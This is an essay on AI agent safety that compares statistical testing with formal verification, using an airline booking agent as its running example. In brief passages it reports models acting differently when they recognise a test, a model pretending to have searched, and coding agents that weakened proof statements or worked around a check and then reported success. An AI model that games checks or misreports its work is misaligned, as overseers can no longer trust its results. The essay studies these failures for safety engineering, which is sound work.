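# Formal Logic and Statistical Machine Learning as Foundations for AI Safety Engineering

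## What a proof and a test each show about an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Companies now use agents for customer support, health care and software development. The language model is a product of statistical machine learning. Its makers fit a very large number of parameters to data, so its behaviour comes from examples rather than written rules. Formal logic, also called symbolic logic, is a much older tool. It is a language with exact rules of meaning and inference, so a machine can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

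Both a proof and a test can support a claim that an AI agent is safe. Most developers test an agent by running it many times and counting what goes wrong, then monitor it once customers start using it. Other researchers want to write the safety rules in logic and prove that the system cannot break them. But tests and proofs establish different things, even for a small commercial agent.

### One request to an airline agent

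*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a test environment in which a language model works at an airline's service desk. The environment includes a database of 2,000 reservations, thirteen tools and a policy document in plain English.

Suppose a customer writes that she wants to cancel a trip. The harness, which is the program around the model, gives the model her message, the policy and a description of each tool. The model then produces text that is either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function. Here it first produces text requesting her user ID, reservation number and reason, and then a call to `get_reservation_details`. An ordinary Python function looks up the reservation, and the harness adds the result to the model's input.

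The model now has to apply the policy. Anyone may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business passengers may cancel, and economy passengers may cancel only if they bought travel insurance that covers their reason. If the passenger has already flown any part of the trip, the agent may not cancel and must transfer her to a human. If the request seems to qualify, the model lists the details, waits for a "yes" and calls `cancel_reservation`, which runs and changes the database.

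The learned model in this system determines what the customer meant, which tool to call with which arguments, and whether the policy allows the call. The functions, the database and the harness are ordinary code. A rule can be enforced by that code or left to the model. If the model names a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the function returns an error and no money moves. The cancellation rules, however, exist only as English sentences in the model's input, and the policy document states that the functions do not check them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as a result, an agent in τ²-bench, a successor to this environment, can cancel a flight that has already flown.

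### What a clean test record is worth

Testing is a form of induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Tests can show progress. When Hong and colleagues replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with the later GPT-5, the share of τ²-bench runs that broke a security or safety requirement fell from 52% to 20%.

Suppose a still better agent makes no mistakes in 10,000 test runs. If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives p ≈ ln(20)/n, or about 3/n, when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it to medical reviewers for trials in which no patient suffered the side effect. With 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher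 than that, 10,000 clean runs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.

The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the record cannot rule out 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million uses would result in about 300 failures. The airline would need three million clean runs to lower the bound to one expected failure per million uses.

Whether that matters depends on the harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that critics underrate testing for common failures, since 299 clean trials are enough to exclude a harm rate of 1% at the same 5% level, and public test sets of 520 prompts already exist. Testing is less informative about rare failures. Passing all 520 prompts barely helps to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate, because it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. Engineers of life-critical systems have historically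 asked for failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ over missions of one to ten hours. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes roughly three billion runs without a failure. The problem is not specific to AI. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini revisit their paper from twenty years earlier, which argued that developers often could not demonstrate very high dependability before operation with the means available, including testing.

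An agent can also have a clean record because the test missed its failures. In *τ-bench*, the scoring program compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent's replies contain the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent still passes if it makes the right change without first asking the customer to confirm it, even though this breaks the policy.

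### When use stops resembling the test

The 3/n bound assumes that runs are independent and drawn from the same mix of situations that the agent will meet in use. Both assumptions are doubtful for agents. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step in a run depends on earlier steps, so a thousand steps are not a thousand independent trials. Counting whole conversations is better, provided each starts afresh. For a dangerous task with several stages, it also matters whether a failed attempt erases the agent's progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that one clean record of ten trials at each of four stages can cover 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

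Inputs change as well. If a storm grounds half the fleet, the airline's agent will receive requests that hardly occurred in testing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) list new applications, world events and seasons among the causes of such shifts. They also found that a detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional type of evaluation as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

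Their remedy is to take real conversations from an earlier model's deployment and have the new model write the next reply. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the queries most likely to produce the bad behaviour, and reports useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested. Testers can therefore draw conclusions somewhat beyond what the raw count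 supports, but they have to trust the extrapolation.

An adversary is harder to handle. Kaur observes that a model's harm rate also depends on who is trying to elicit the harm, and how. A customer who discovers a wording that gets flown tickets refunded will use it every time, and may publish it. For her, the agent's failure rate is close to one, whatever it was across 10,000 ordinary requests. Testers can attack the agent themselves (known as red-teaming), and a skilled campaign may provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. But its result still covers only attacks like those the testers tried.

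### What a proof covers

A company with much to lose from a single incident wants to know whether it can rule an action out. Hong and colleagues contrast this with the question of how an agent usually behaves. Deduction can rule an action out because, if the premises hold, the conclusion holds in every case.

Formal verification applies deduction to systems. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes its three inputs as a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. The property, or specification, is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. The verifier outputs yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property.

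One specification for the airline might be that, for every reservation r, if `cancel_reservation(r)` succeeds, then the passenger has flown no segment of r. The current code does not meet this specification. Suppose an engineer adds a check at the top of the function that returns an error if the passenger has flown any segment. A verifier can then examine every path through the function and confirm that each path to the line that cancels passes the check first. If another function can write to the same record, the proof has to cover that one too. The proof does not depend on the customer's wording or the language model, so it also holds for untested requests, unknown attackers, and a different model.

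The proof, however, applies only to the model that the verifier examined. If the airline's database records departures ten minutes after they happen, a passenger in the air can still get a refund, even though the theorem remains true. The proof also doesn't cover anything outside the specification, so the agent may keep quoting the wrong baggage fee.

A verification method is sound if whatever it declares proven is true of the model it works on, and complete if it can prove everything that is true of that model. Engineers who want guarantees insist on soundness and often give up some completeness to keep the work manageable. They commonly do this through over-approximation, which replaces the model with a coarser one that includes every behaviour the system can show, and possibly some it cannot. For example, the coarser model might let a flight's status go from "flying" back to "available",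 which never happens in the original. Anything the verifier proves about the coarser model still holds for the original, but the verifier may also report a violation that could never occur, such as a refund on a flown ticket. Seshia and colleagues warn that in a setting as open as city traffic, there can be so many of these false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice.

Three kinds of program do most of this work:

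- A solver takes a logical formula and searches for values that make it true, or proves that there are none. An engineer can ask it for a reservation that the code would cancel and the policy forbids. SAT solvers deal with true-or-false variables only, while SMT solvers also deal with numbers, which the 24-hour rule needs.
- A model checker deals with systems that change step by step. It explores the states that the system can reach and looks for a route to a forbidden one, such as a cancellation that comes before the customer's "yes". If it finds a route, that is the counterexample.
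- A proof assistant checks, one inference at a time, a proof that a person or another program has written. This takes more labour, but it can handle statements that are beyond automatic search.

Testing and proof provide different kinds of evidence, which are hard to compare directly but can be combined. In the older debate over critical software, Bertolino and Strigini distinguish a "statistical" position, which asks for inference from realistic testing or operation, from a "perfectionist" one, which asks for convincing signs that the software has no defects. They note that the two camps state their requirements differently, so their results can't be compared directly. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows how to combine the evidence when a proof covers all inputs except a remainder. The overall failure rate is then the share of inputs in the remainder times the failure rate within it.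 If the remainder held one input in a million, about 3,000 runs drawn from it without a failure would support a claimed overall failure rate of one in a billion, which would otherwise take three billion runs. This calculation requires knowing the size of the remainder, which is hard when customers type free text.

### From written rules to learned models

AI research began with a plan close to writing the whole agent as rules, which would let engineers prove things about all of it. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, proposed to state what a system needs to know in a formal language and let a general-purpose algorithm derive what it should do. Belle's *On the relevance of logic for AI* points out that outsiders can inspect such a system and improve it by adding a statement. The approach worked in small, controlled settings. The paper quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski on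 the "blocks world" of early computer vision, where every object was a rectangular solid with the same paint under fixed lighting. The hand-made methods did not scale up to real objects, which have complicated shapes and are seen in changing light. Language gave similar trouble. An automated airline clerk built this way would need a rule for each way of asking for a refund and would fail at the first phrasing its programmers had not foreseen, a weakness engineers call brittleness.

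Learning from data meant that designers did not have to foresee everything. Models with millions and later billions of parameters picked up regularities that nobody had been able to write down, and by the 2010s they dominated vision and language. But nobody could tell from the parameters what the system would do in a new case. Logic was still used in planning, databases and verification. Some researchers had wanted both approaches from early on. Maruyama's *Symbolic and Statistical Theories of Cognition* cites a 1991 article by Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, who thought that numerical networks were poor at reasoning and that logical systems were poor at the uncertain analogies that produce new hypotheses.

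### Capability and assurance

Minsky's criticism of neural networks is that learned systems cannot reason well without symbols. This is a claim about capability, but people often confuse it with a claim about assurance, that only logic can justify trust in a learned system. Maruyama makes both kinds of claim, arguing that a combination of symbolic and statistical AI would be easier to verify and closer to general intelligence.

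The capability claim depends on what learned systems can do, and it has looked doubtful for some time. Maruyama mentions evidence that deep learning can make automated theorem proving, a core task of the symbolic school, more efficient. This evidence does not settle the question of assurance. Even if an agent reasoned superbly without any symbols, the airline would still have only a bound of 3/n. A verified check would prevent even a poor reasoner from cancelling a flown trip, though the agent might still serve the customer badly in other ways.

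The claim that only a proof can give assurance to someone deciding whether to release an agent is probably too strong. A few hundred trials without a failure can justify a good deal of trust when failures do little harm and the inputs stay much the same. A proof also assumes a description of the world that people can confirm only by observation.

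## Choosing which part of the system to reason about in logic

The proof sketched for the airline covered one Python function, `cancel_reservation`. Engineers can apply logic to other parts of an agent too, and what they can prove depends heavily on which part they pick. They could replace the language model with machine-learned rules that a person can read, or keep a learned model and have a symbolic program do the planning. They could also try to prove properties of the network's arithmetic, or prove properties of the ordinary code around it.

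### Learning rules instead of parameters

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a kind of machine learning that produces a logic program. The user supplies positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, all written as logical facts and rules. The learner searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply every positive example and none of the negative ones.

For the airline, the positive examples could be past reservations that staff rightly cancelled, and the negative ones those they rightly refused to cancel. The learner might return two rules:

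- may_cancel(r) if unflown(r) and booked_within_24h(r)
- may_cancel(r) if unflown(r) and business(r)

Anyone at the airline can read these, and they are easy to check. Suppose some reservation r is both cancellable and flown. In a logic program, may_cancel(r) holds only if one of the rules produces it, and both rules require unflown(r). The background rules out a reservation that is both flown and unflown, so the supposition leads to a contradiction and no such reservation exists. Resolution, a standard procedure, finds this kind of contradiction automatically.

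If the examples had included no flown business tickets, the learner might have left unflown(r) out of the second rule. The proof would then fail, and the engineer could see which rule lacked the condition and add it by hand. She could also have put "no flown reservation may be cancelled" in the background from the start, because many ILP systems never return a program that contradicts their background. Developers of neural networks can usually only add a penalty for breaking the rule during training, which makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out.

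ILP also lets users restrict which predicates appear in a rule and how long the rule may be, and these restrictions allow it to learn from few examples. Renaming a predicate or repeating an example mostly leaves the result unchanged. However, reversing the label on a single example can produce a completely different program, which is a concern if busy service staff supply the labels. Some ILP systems tolerate such errors, but they then don't guarantee that the program will meet requirements given through examples.

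The main objection is that ILP performs far worse than neural networks on almost every task. Deep learning now dominates even areas where ILP once did well, such as predicting protein structure. Part of the gap may be due to investment, since around 2020 there were about 130 listed ILP researchers worldwide and about 420 researchers at a single deep-learning laboratory. But more money would not remove the need for symbolic input. If a customer writes "my mum's in hospital and I can't make Thursday", her message has to be converted into something like reason(r, illness) before any rule applies to her. The airline bought a language model to do that conversion.

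The airline could still use ILP in a smaller role, to generate explicit candidate rules from labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Staff could then read the rules, correct them and use them as a specification for another system.

### Joining a learned part to a symbolic one

Many researchers would rather combine logic and machine learning. In a hybrid or neurosymbolic system, a neural network typically interprets images or language and a symbolic program does the planning or reasoning. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, defends this division of labour in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. He argues that these models have persistent weaknesses in planning, reasoning and generalisation, and that classical methods can help with them. Belle and Maruyama add that explicit rules help with assurance because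 they are easier to inspect and verify.

Marcus's main evidence is a robot experiment from Tufts University. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a simulated robot arm play a version of the Towers of Hanoi. The robot has to move a tower of blocks from one platform to another, one block at a time, and may never put a larger block on a smaller one. The first method used π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a single network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs arm movements. It was fine-tuned on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games. The second used a hybrid system that learned the rules of the game, and a separate movement skill for each step, from 50 demonstrations of single moves. A classical planner then worked out the sequence of moves.

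The hybrid completed 95% of three-block games, compared with 34% for the learned model. Neither system had trained on full games with four blocks. On those games, the hybrid completed 78% and the learned model completed none. Training the hybrid took 34 minutes and 0.85 megajoules of energy, while training the learned model took 40 hours and 68.5 megajoules.

The three-block result is only weak evidence that purely learned systems reason badly, though Marcus reads the experiment as further support for that view. Duggan and colleagues also tested single moves, where the hybrid succeeded 99% of the time and the learned model 87%. A three-block game takes seven moves. If each move succeeded or failed independently, the hybrid would finish 0.99⁷, or 93%, of its games and the learned model 0.87⁷, or 38%, close to the 95% and 34% in the experiment. Unreliable grasping alone could therefore account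 for most of the gap, although independence is a simplification because the learned model's failures clustered early in the game. Duggan and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to execution errors. They also gave a second version of the learned model a correct plan, one step at a time, and it finished no three-block games.

The four-block result is better evidence for explicit planning. The learned model tended to start as if there were only three blocks, putting the first one on the wrong platform. But the version with the correct plan made the same mistake, so the model had trouble following instructions as well as making plans.

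Hybrids also did better in other robot studies, but by smaller margins. *NS-VLA* (2026) describes a hybrid that splits each instruction into basic steps and moves to the next step only when its preconditions hold. In 100 trials each on a real robot arm, the hybrid succeeded 60% of the time and the learned baseline 40%. Marcus cautions that the hybrid approach is a starting point, not a panacea, and that the Tufts system was purpose-built for its task.

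The usual reply is that learned models keep gaining abilities through scale that their critics thought needed symbolic machinery. The Tufts study provides slight evidence of this. When the researchers asked three general vision-language models to plan the Hanoi games, the two small ones, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, produced no valid plan in 50 attempts. GPT-5 produced an optimal plan 84% of the time. Duggan and colleagues conclude that such models are unreliable planners, which is fair given a 16% failure rate, but a reader who expects scale to keep helping could cite the same results.

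In 2026, stronger evidence from mathematics made it hard to maintain that learned models cannot carry out long chains of reasoning. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes a system that solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, including two that had been open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars per problem. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in October OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts reporting new results, many of them with formal proofs.

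Mathematicians nonetheless kept a symbolic component. In AlphaProof Nexus, a language model proposes proofs and Lean, a proof assistant, checks them. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* distinguishes such formal systems from informal ones, which write their arguments in ordinary language and need human experts to check them. The language model's role in finding proofs weakens the claim that reasoning requires symbols, but the use of Lean to catch mistakes somewhat supports the claim that trusting the results requires them.

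When a system combines logic with machine learning, its logical guarantees cover only the symbolic part. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a household agent whose planner can generate only actions whose preconditions hold in its description of the room, so it will never plan to take milk from a fridge described as closed. But a vision-language model produces that description, and if it labels a closed fridge as open, the planner could still plan to take milk from it without opening it first.

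The airline would face the same problem if a language model turned each conversation into facts and a rule program decided on the refund. The database records whether the passenger has flown, so the program's answer on that point would be as reliable as the database. But the language model would determine from her message whether her reason counts as illness under the insurance policy, and the rule program could not correct a mistake in that interpretation.

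### Proving properties of the network

A neural network is a long formula built from multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Because the formula is exact, a verifier can calculate limits on the output for a range of inputs at once.

Take a tiny network with two inputs and the output y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and an engineer wants to prove that y is always above 0.1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the formula:

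1. x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.4 + 0.1, 0.6 + 0.3] = [0.5, 0.9].
2. x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.4 − 0.3, 0.6 − 0.1] = [0.1, 0.5].
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes nothing.
4. y lies in [0.5 − 0.5, 0.9 − 0.1] = [0, 0.8].

This bound is sound, since y never leaves it, but it is too loose to prove that y is always above 0.1. Both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged here, so the formula simplifies to y = 2x₂, and the true range is [0.2, 0.6], which satisfies the property. The interval method misses this because it treats the two brackets as unrelated. For y to reach 0, x₁ would have to be 0.4 in the first bracket and 0.6 in the second. Any over-approximation can cause this kind of false alarm.

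The engineer can tighten the bound by splitting the range of x₁ into pieces and bounding y on each piece separately. If each piece has width w, the lower bound on y is 0.2 − w. Two pieces give 0.1, just short of what she needs, and four give 0.15, which proves the property. Splitting works badly with many inputs, however, because halving the range of each of n inputs produces 2ⁿ boxes.

Another remedy is to keep the formulas instead of reducing them to numbers, which here would show that y = 2x₂. This becomes harder when a ReLU's input could be positive or negative. The verifier then has to consider both cases or replace the ReLU with a looser shape that contains both. With n such ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Complete verifiers work through them, discarding as many as they can, and will settle the question given enough time. Incomplete verifiers stop at a bound and may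 return "unknown".

Researchers have mostly proved two kinds of property this way. The first concerns a region of inputs that has a physical meaning. For example, ACAS Xu, an experimental system for preventing aircraft collisions, includes 45 small networks with 300 ReLUs each. In 2017, researchers proved that many of these networks do not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. The second kind is local robustness, which means that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. A robustness proof covers infinitely many altered versions of one photograph, but it does not extend to other photographs.

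The networks have grown much larger since then. Around 2020, complete verifiers could handle thousands of ReLUs and incomplete ones about 100,000. In 2022, the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, included problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. These problems tested robustness, and some allowed changes to only a single pixel. The size of network a verifier can handle depends heavily on the size of the region the engineer asks about.

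Language models are much larger still. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Language models also multiply quantities that each depend on the input, which loosens the bounds further. Even with a much faster verifier, the airline would have no property to verify, because "the customer has already flown" doesn't correspond to a box of numbers at the network's input. Rewording a request also isn't a small numerical change, so a robustness proof would not protect against a customer who finds a phrasing that works.

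Network verification suits small learned components with numerical inputs. If the airline used a small network to score refund claims for fraud, an engineer could try to prove that raising the amount claimed never lowers the score. She would need a different method for the language model at the centre of the agent.

### Proving the software around the model

The ordinary code around the model includes the harness, the tools, the compiler and the operating system. Engineers have known for decades how to prove such code correct, and the objection to doing so was nearly always the amount of work it took.

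CompCert and seL4 became the standard examples of verified software. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source program allows. seL4 is a verified microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can reach which parts of memory. A verified kernel can confine an AI agent's process to the memory and devices it has permission to use, whatever the model outputs.

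People often mix up person-years and calendar years when they quote the effort behind these projects. The seL4 team estimated its own effort at about 20 person-years and finished the first full proof in 2009, roughly five years after starting. Wang and colleagues put the first verified version of CompCert at about three person-years, spread over five calendar years. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that seL4 took twenty years to prove and CompCert six, but both figures are wrong if read as calendar time. The figure of six is probably the labour on a later, larger version of CompCert. The distinction matters to anyone planning a proof, because a team can finish sooner by hiring more people, up to a point.

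AI agents have changed these costs. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a system called AlphaProof Code had verified core parts of Signal, the protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. The work took four weeks. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and AI models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote the proofs in Lean, audited the result, and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to check.

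The proof is about compiled code, so it also covers mistakes that a compiler might introduce. The agents first had to describe in Lean how an Arm processor's instructions, registers and memory behave, and how Linux runs a process. Tom's Hardware reports 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for showing that the machine instructions match it. The summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million lines". The two counts may not cover the same files, and line counts are a poor measure of effort when agents do the writing.

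The number of lines that people must take on trust is more informative. Libnanews' *Signal* puts it at about 26,000, made up of the specifications and the description of the machine. If those are wrong, the millions of lines that rest on them prove the wrong thing. Libnanews also reports that the proof assumes the low-level cryptographic components meet their contracts. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the code examined was a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, which leaves out part of Signal's library and the whole phone app. According to Tom's Hardware, the proof probably would not catch code added to the app to copy a user's messages.

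The researchers checked that their method could distinguish secure code from insecure code. They put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. It found no new flaws in the current version.

Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that the team benefited during the four weeks from earlier formal work on smaller portions of the code, and that Google would not disclose the project's cost. Some of that earlier work began in 2023, when Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, started formally analysing the protocol's key exchange. Cryspen later joined the design of a new component from the start (Bhargavan, 2025, *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*).

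| Project | Human effort | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, first verified version | about 3 person-years | 5 years |
| seL4, first full proof | about 20 person-years | about 5 years |
| CompCert, port from Rocq to Lean | one expert directing AI agents | about 6 weeks |
| Signal, core protocol code | not disclosed | 4 weeks |

The third row comes from Wang and colleagues, who moved CompCert's verified core from Rocq, its original proof assistant, to Lean. One expert directed the agents, and only three of his 1,071 interventions gave technical direction. A port is easier than a new proof because somebody has already found the argument, but a smaller project that was not a port shows a similar saving. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that an AI-assisted proof about part of the Move programming language took 27 working days, against the project's own estimate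 of five to six months without AI.

Proofs down to machine code are still much longer than the programs they cover. *SafeJIT* (2026) needed about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, on two types of processor. The ratio was 45 to 1 for the first version and rose to 75 to 1 as its developers added optimisations. An airline that changes its booking software every week would have to update such a proof just as often, with agents cheap enough to run each time.

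### What cheap proofs leave for people to do

If agents can produce proofs at this rate, the remaining work is deciding what to prove. The DeepMind researchers, quoted in Tom's Hardware, say that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications".

The port of CompCert nearly failed in this way. Agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and the translated files built without errors. An audit then found that 1,091 of the statements had become just "True". Lean would have accepted a trivial proof of each one, and the compiler would have had over a thousand theorems that proved nothing about it. Wang and colleagues caught this because they compared the statements with the original before starting on the proofs, a check that isn't possible for a project that writes its specification from scratch.

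Subtler mistakes can get past a proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) lists several defects that remained in security software after AI coding agents had written and verified it. An encoder was correct for only one of its possible settings, and a key derivation passed all the prover's checks with its parts in the wrong order. In another case, the agent worked around a weak check and reported success, which is a reason to worry about letting the same agent write the code, the specification and the proof.

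Some teams respond by dividing authority between agents and people. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents write and repair proofs for a widely used compression library and may suggest changes to the specifications, but a person has to approve each change. A proof that the decoder handles memory safely can be sound and useful, but it would not have stopped the attack that made the library notorious and made people want such a proof. The attackers tampered with the library through its release and build process.

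Proving the surrounding software correct is probably the most practical of these approaches for the airline, since the methods work on real programs and have become much quicker. But proving the harness and `cancel_reservation` correct as they stand would not stop refunds on flown tickets, because neither contains a rule against them. The fifth choice addresses this by putting a gate between the model and its tools to check each action against explicit rules before it runs. The language model can then remain unchanged and unproven, provided someone can state the rules exactly.

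## Writing safety requirements that can be checked

Before the airline's engineer can put a gate in front of `cancel_reservation`, she has to specify exactly what the gate should refuse. If that specification is wrong, the airline can still pay out the refund it wanted to prevent, even if the proof is flawless. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) describes how a specification can be too weak and let unsafe systems pass, or too strong and reject correct ones. Byron Cook, who leads automated reasoning at Amazon Web Services (AWS), says in El Español's *El futuro de la inteligencia artificial es neurosimbólico, no estadístico* that defining what to prove is by far the hardest part of the work.

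### From a policy sentence to a rule

The airline's policy reads "If any portion of the flight has already been flown, the agent cannot help". That seems clear, but the engineer still has several things to settle:

- **The action.** "Cannot help" might cover cancelling a trip, changing it, or answering a question about lost luggage. She limits the rule to calls to `cancel_reservation`.
- **The record.** Code can't look out of the window, so "flown" has to mean something in the database, such as a segment with the status "departed". Whether the database matches the aircraft is a separate problem.
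- **The quantity.** "Any portion" means at least one segment of the trip.
- **The moment.** The status has to be the one when the call runs. The agent may have looked it up ten minutes earlier, before take-off.

The airline's earlier specification then includes a time and a database status: if `cancel_reservation(r)` succeeds at time t, no segment of r has the status "departed" at t.

A small slip can ruin a requirement. Suppose a function must refuse a refund when any segment of a trip has departed, but someone writes "every" instead of "any". A passenger who had flown out but not yet flown back could then get a refund on the whole trip. Both versions resemble the policy at a glance, and a verifier could prove a program correct against either one.

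### How rarely anyone states the rules

Most researchers who test agents for safety never write a policy sentence. Hong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. They searched a large preprint archive for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 553 candidates. After they dropped papers on robotics and reinforcement learning, where "agent" and "policy" mean something else, 413 remained. A small language model screened the titles and abstracts, and its labels agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 100. They then inspected the remaining 301 by hand and kept 80.

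Of those 80 benchmarks, 49 (61%) give the agent no safety or security requirement. Another 19 (24%) give only a goal, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Five state checkable rules that apply to every task, and two state checkable rules for single tasks. The researchers could not classify the other five.

A benchmark that states no rules still requires certain behavior. AgentHarm requires an agent to refuse to help forge a passport, although its instructions contain no rule that safety comes before the user's wishes. Designers also disagree about what common sense requires. One benchmark requires an agent to ask permission every time before it shares private information, while another requires it to judge for itself whether sharing suits the social setting.

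These figures describe what researchers chose to measure, and companies may have stricter internal rules. A benchmark with unstated expectations can be a fair test of a model's judgement, but an engineer can't turn it into a pass/fail check.

### How many stated rules code can enforce

Hong and colleagues next took policies with checkable rules and asked which rules ordinary program code could enforce. They left out the two benchmarks with rules for single tasks. Four of the other five concern customer service, so they chose the most widely used of these, τ²-bench, with its airline policy. They also included CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car. They treated each sentence of the two policies as a candidate rule.

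They also wanted a high-stakes field, so they picked MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for electronic medical records. The benchmark had no safety policy, so language models wrote one. GPT-5.2 produced 50 rules from a description of the assistant and its tools. Another 38 came from an automated hazard analysis, which lists ways a system could cause harm and derives a requirement from each. The analysis generated 5,138 requirements, which the researchers reduced by sampling and merging.

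They then removed sentences that only gave information, sentences about things outside the agent's control, and medical rules that the model had made up and the tools could not support.

| Benchmark | Candidate rules | In scope | Enforceable in code | Share of enforceable rules that need only a check on the tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline) | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) | 65% |
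| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) | 47% |
| All three | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) | 66% |

A check on the tool call might confirm that the person asking to cancel a ticket owns it. Three other simple methods are fixed formats for the model's output, confirmation prompts that the program issues itself, and pre-written replies. Together, these methods cover 95% of the enforceable rules. The remaining five rules, all medical, require the program to track the order of events or where information came from.

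The 74% is an average over three very different policies. Without the medical policy, which was written by a model, it would be 86%. Some of the rules counted as enforceable still have no code to enforce them. Hong and colleagues built checks for 23 of the 34 enforceable medical rules, and one more already existed. The other ten needed medical knowledge that nobody on the team had, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The researchers consider 74% a lower bound, since other techniques might enforce more. That is reasonable for these three policies, but two human-written policies are weak evidence for a claim about commercial agents in general.

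### The rules that resisted

The 33 rules that code could not enforce share four themes:

- **Tone.** A medical assistant has to stay neutral and avoid giving a medical opinion.
- **"No hallucination".** The airline agent may only pass on information from the customer or the tools. A program can compare a quoted fare with the database, but a remark that a connection is "usually an easy one" has no record to compare it with.
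- **Following a procedure.** The agent has to collect the customer's details before it asks about the trip. Code can control the order of tool calls, but these steps are questions in a conversation. Splitting the agent into two, one for each stage, would enforce the order at the cost of a redesign.
- **Common sense.** Some rules look precise and still need interpretation.

Hong and colleagues' example of the last theme is a sentence in the airline's policy: "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it". Customers can ask explicitly in countless ways. The researchers suggest a replacement that code can enforce, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer's message is exactly the word "compensation". A one-line comparison would do it, but the results often differ from what the policy's writers meant:

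| Situation | Original policy | Exact-word rule |
|---|---|---|
| The customer writes that the airline owes her money for the delay | Allowed | Blocked |
| The customer writes "I'd like compensation, please" | Allowed | Blocked |
| The agent tells her that replying "compensation" will get her a voucher, and she does | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The agent promises a voucher in a message and calls no tool | Forbidden | Not checked |

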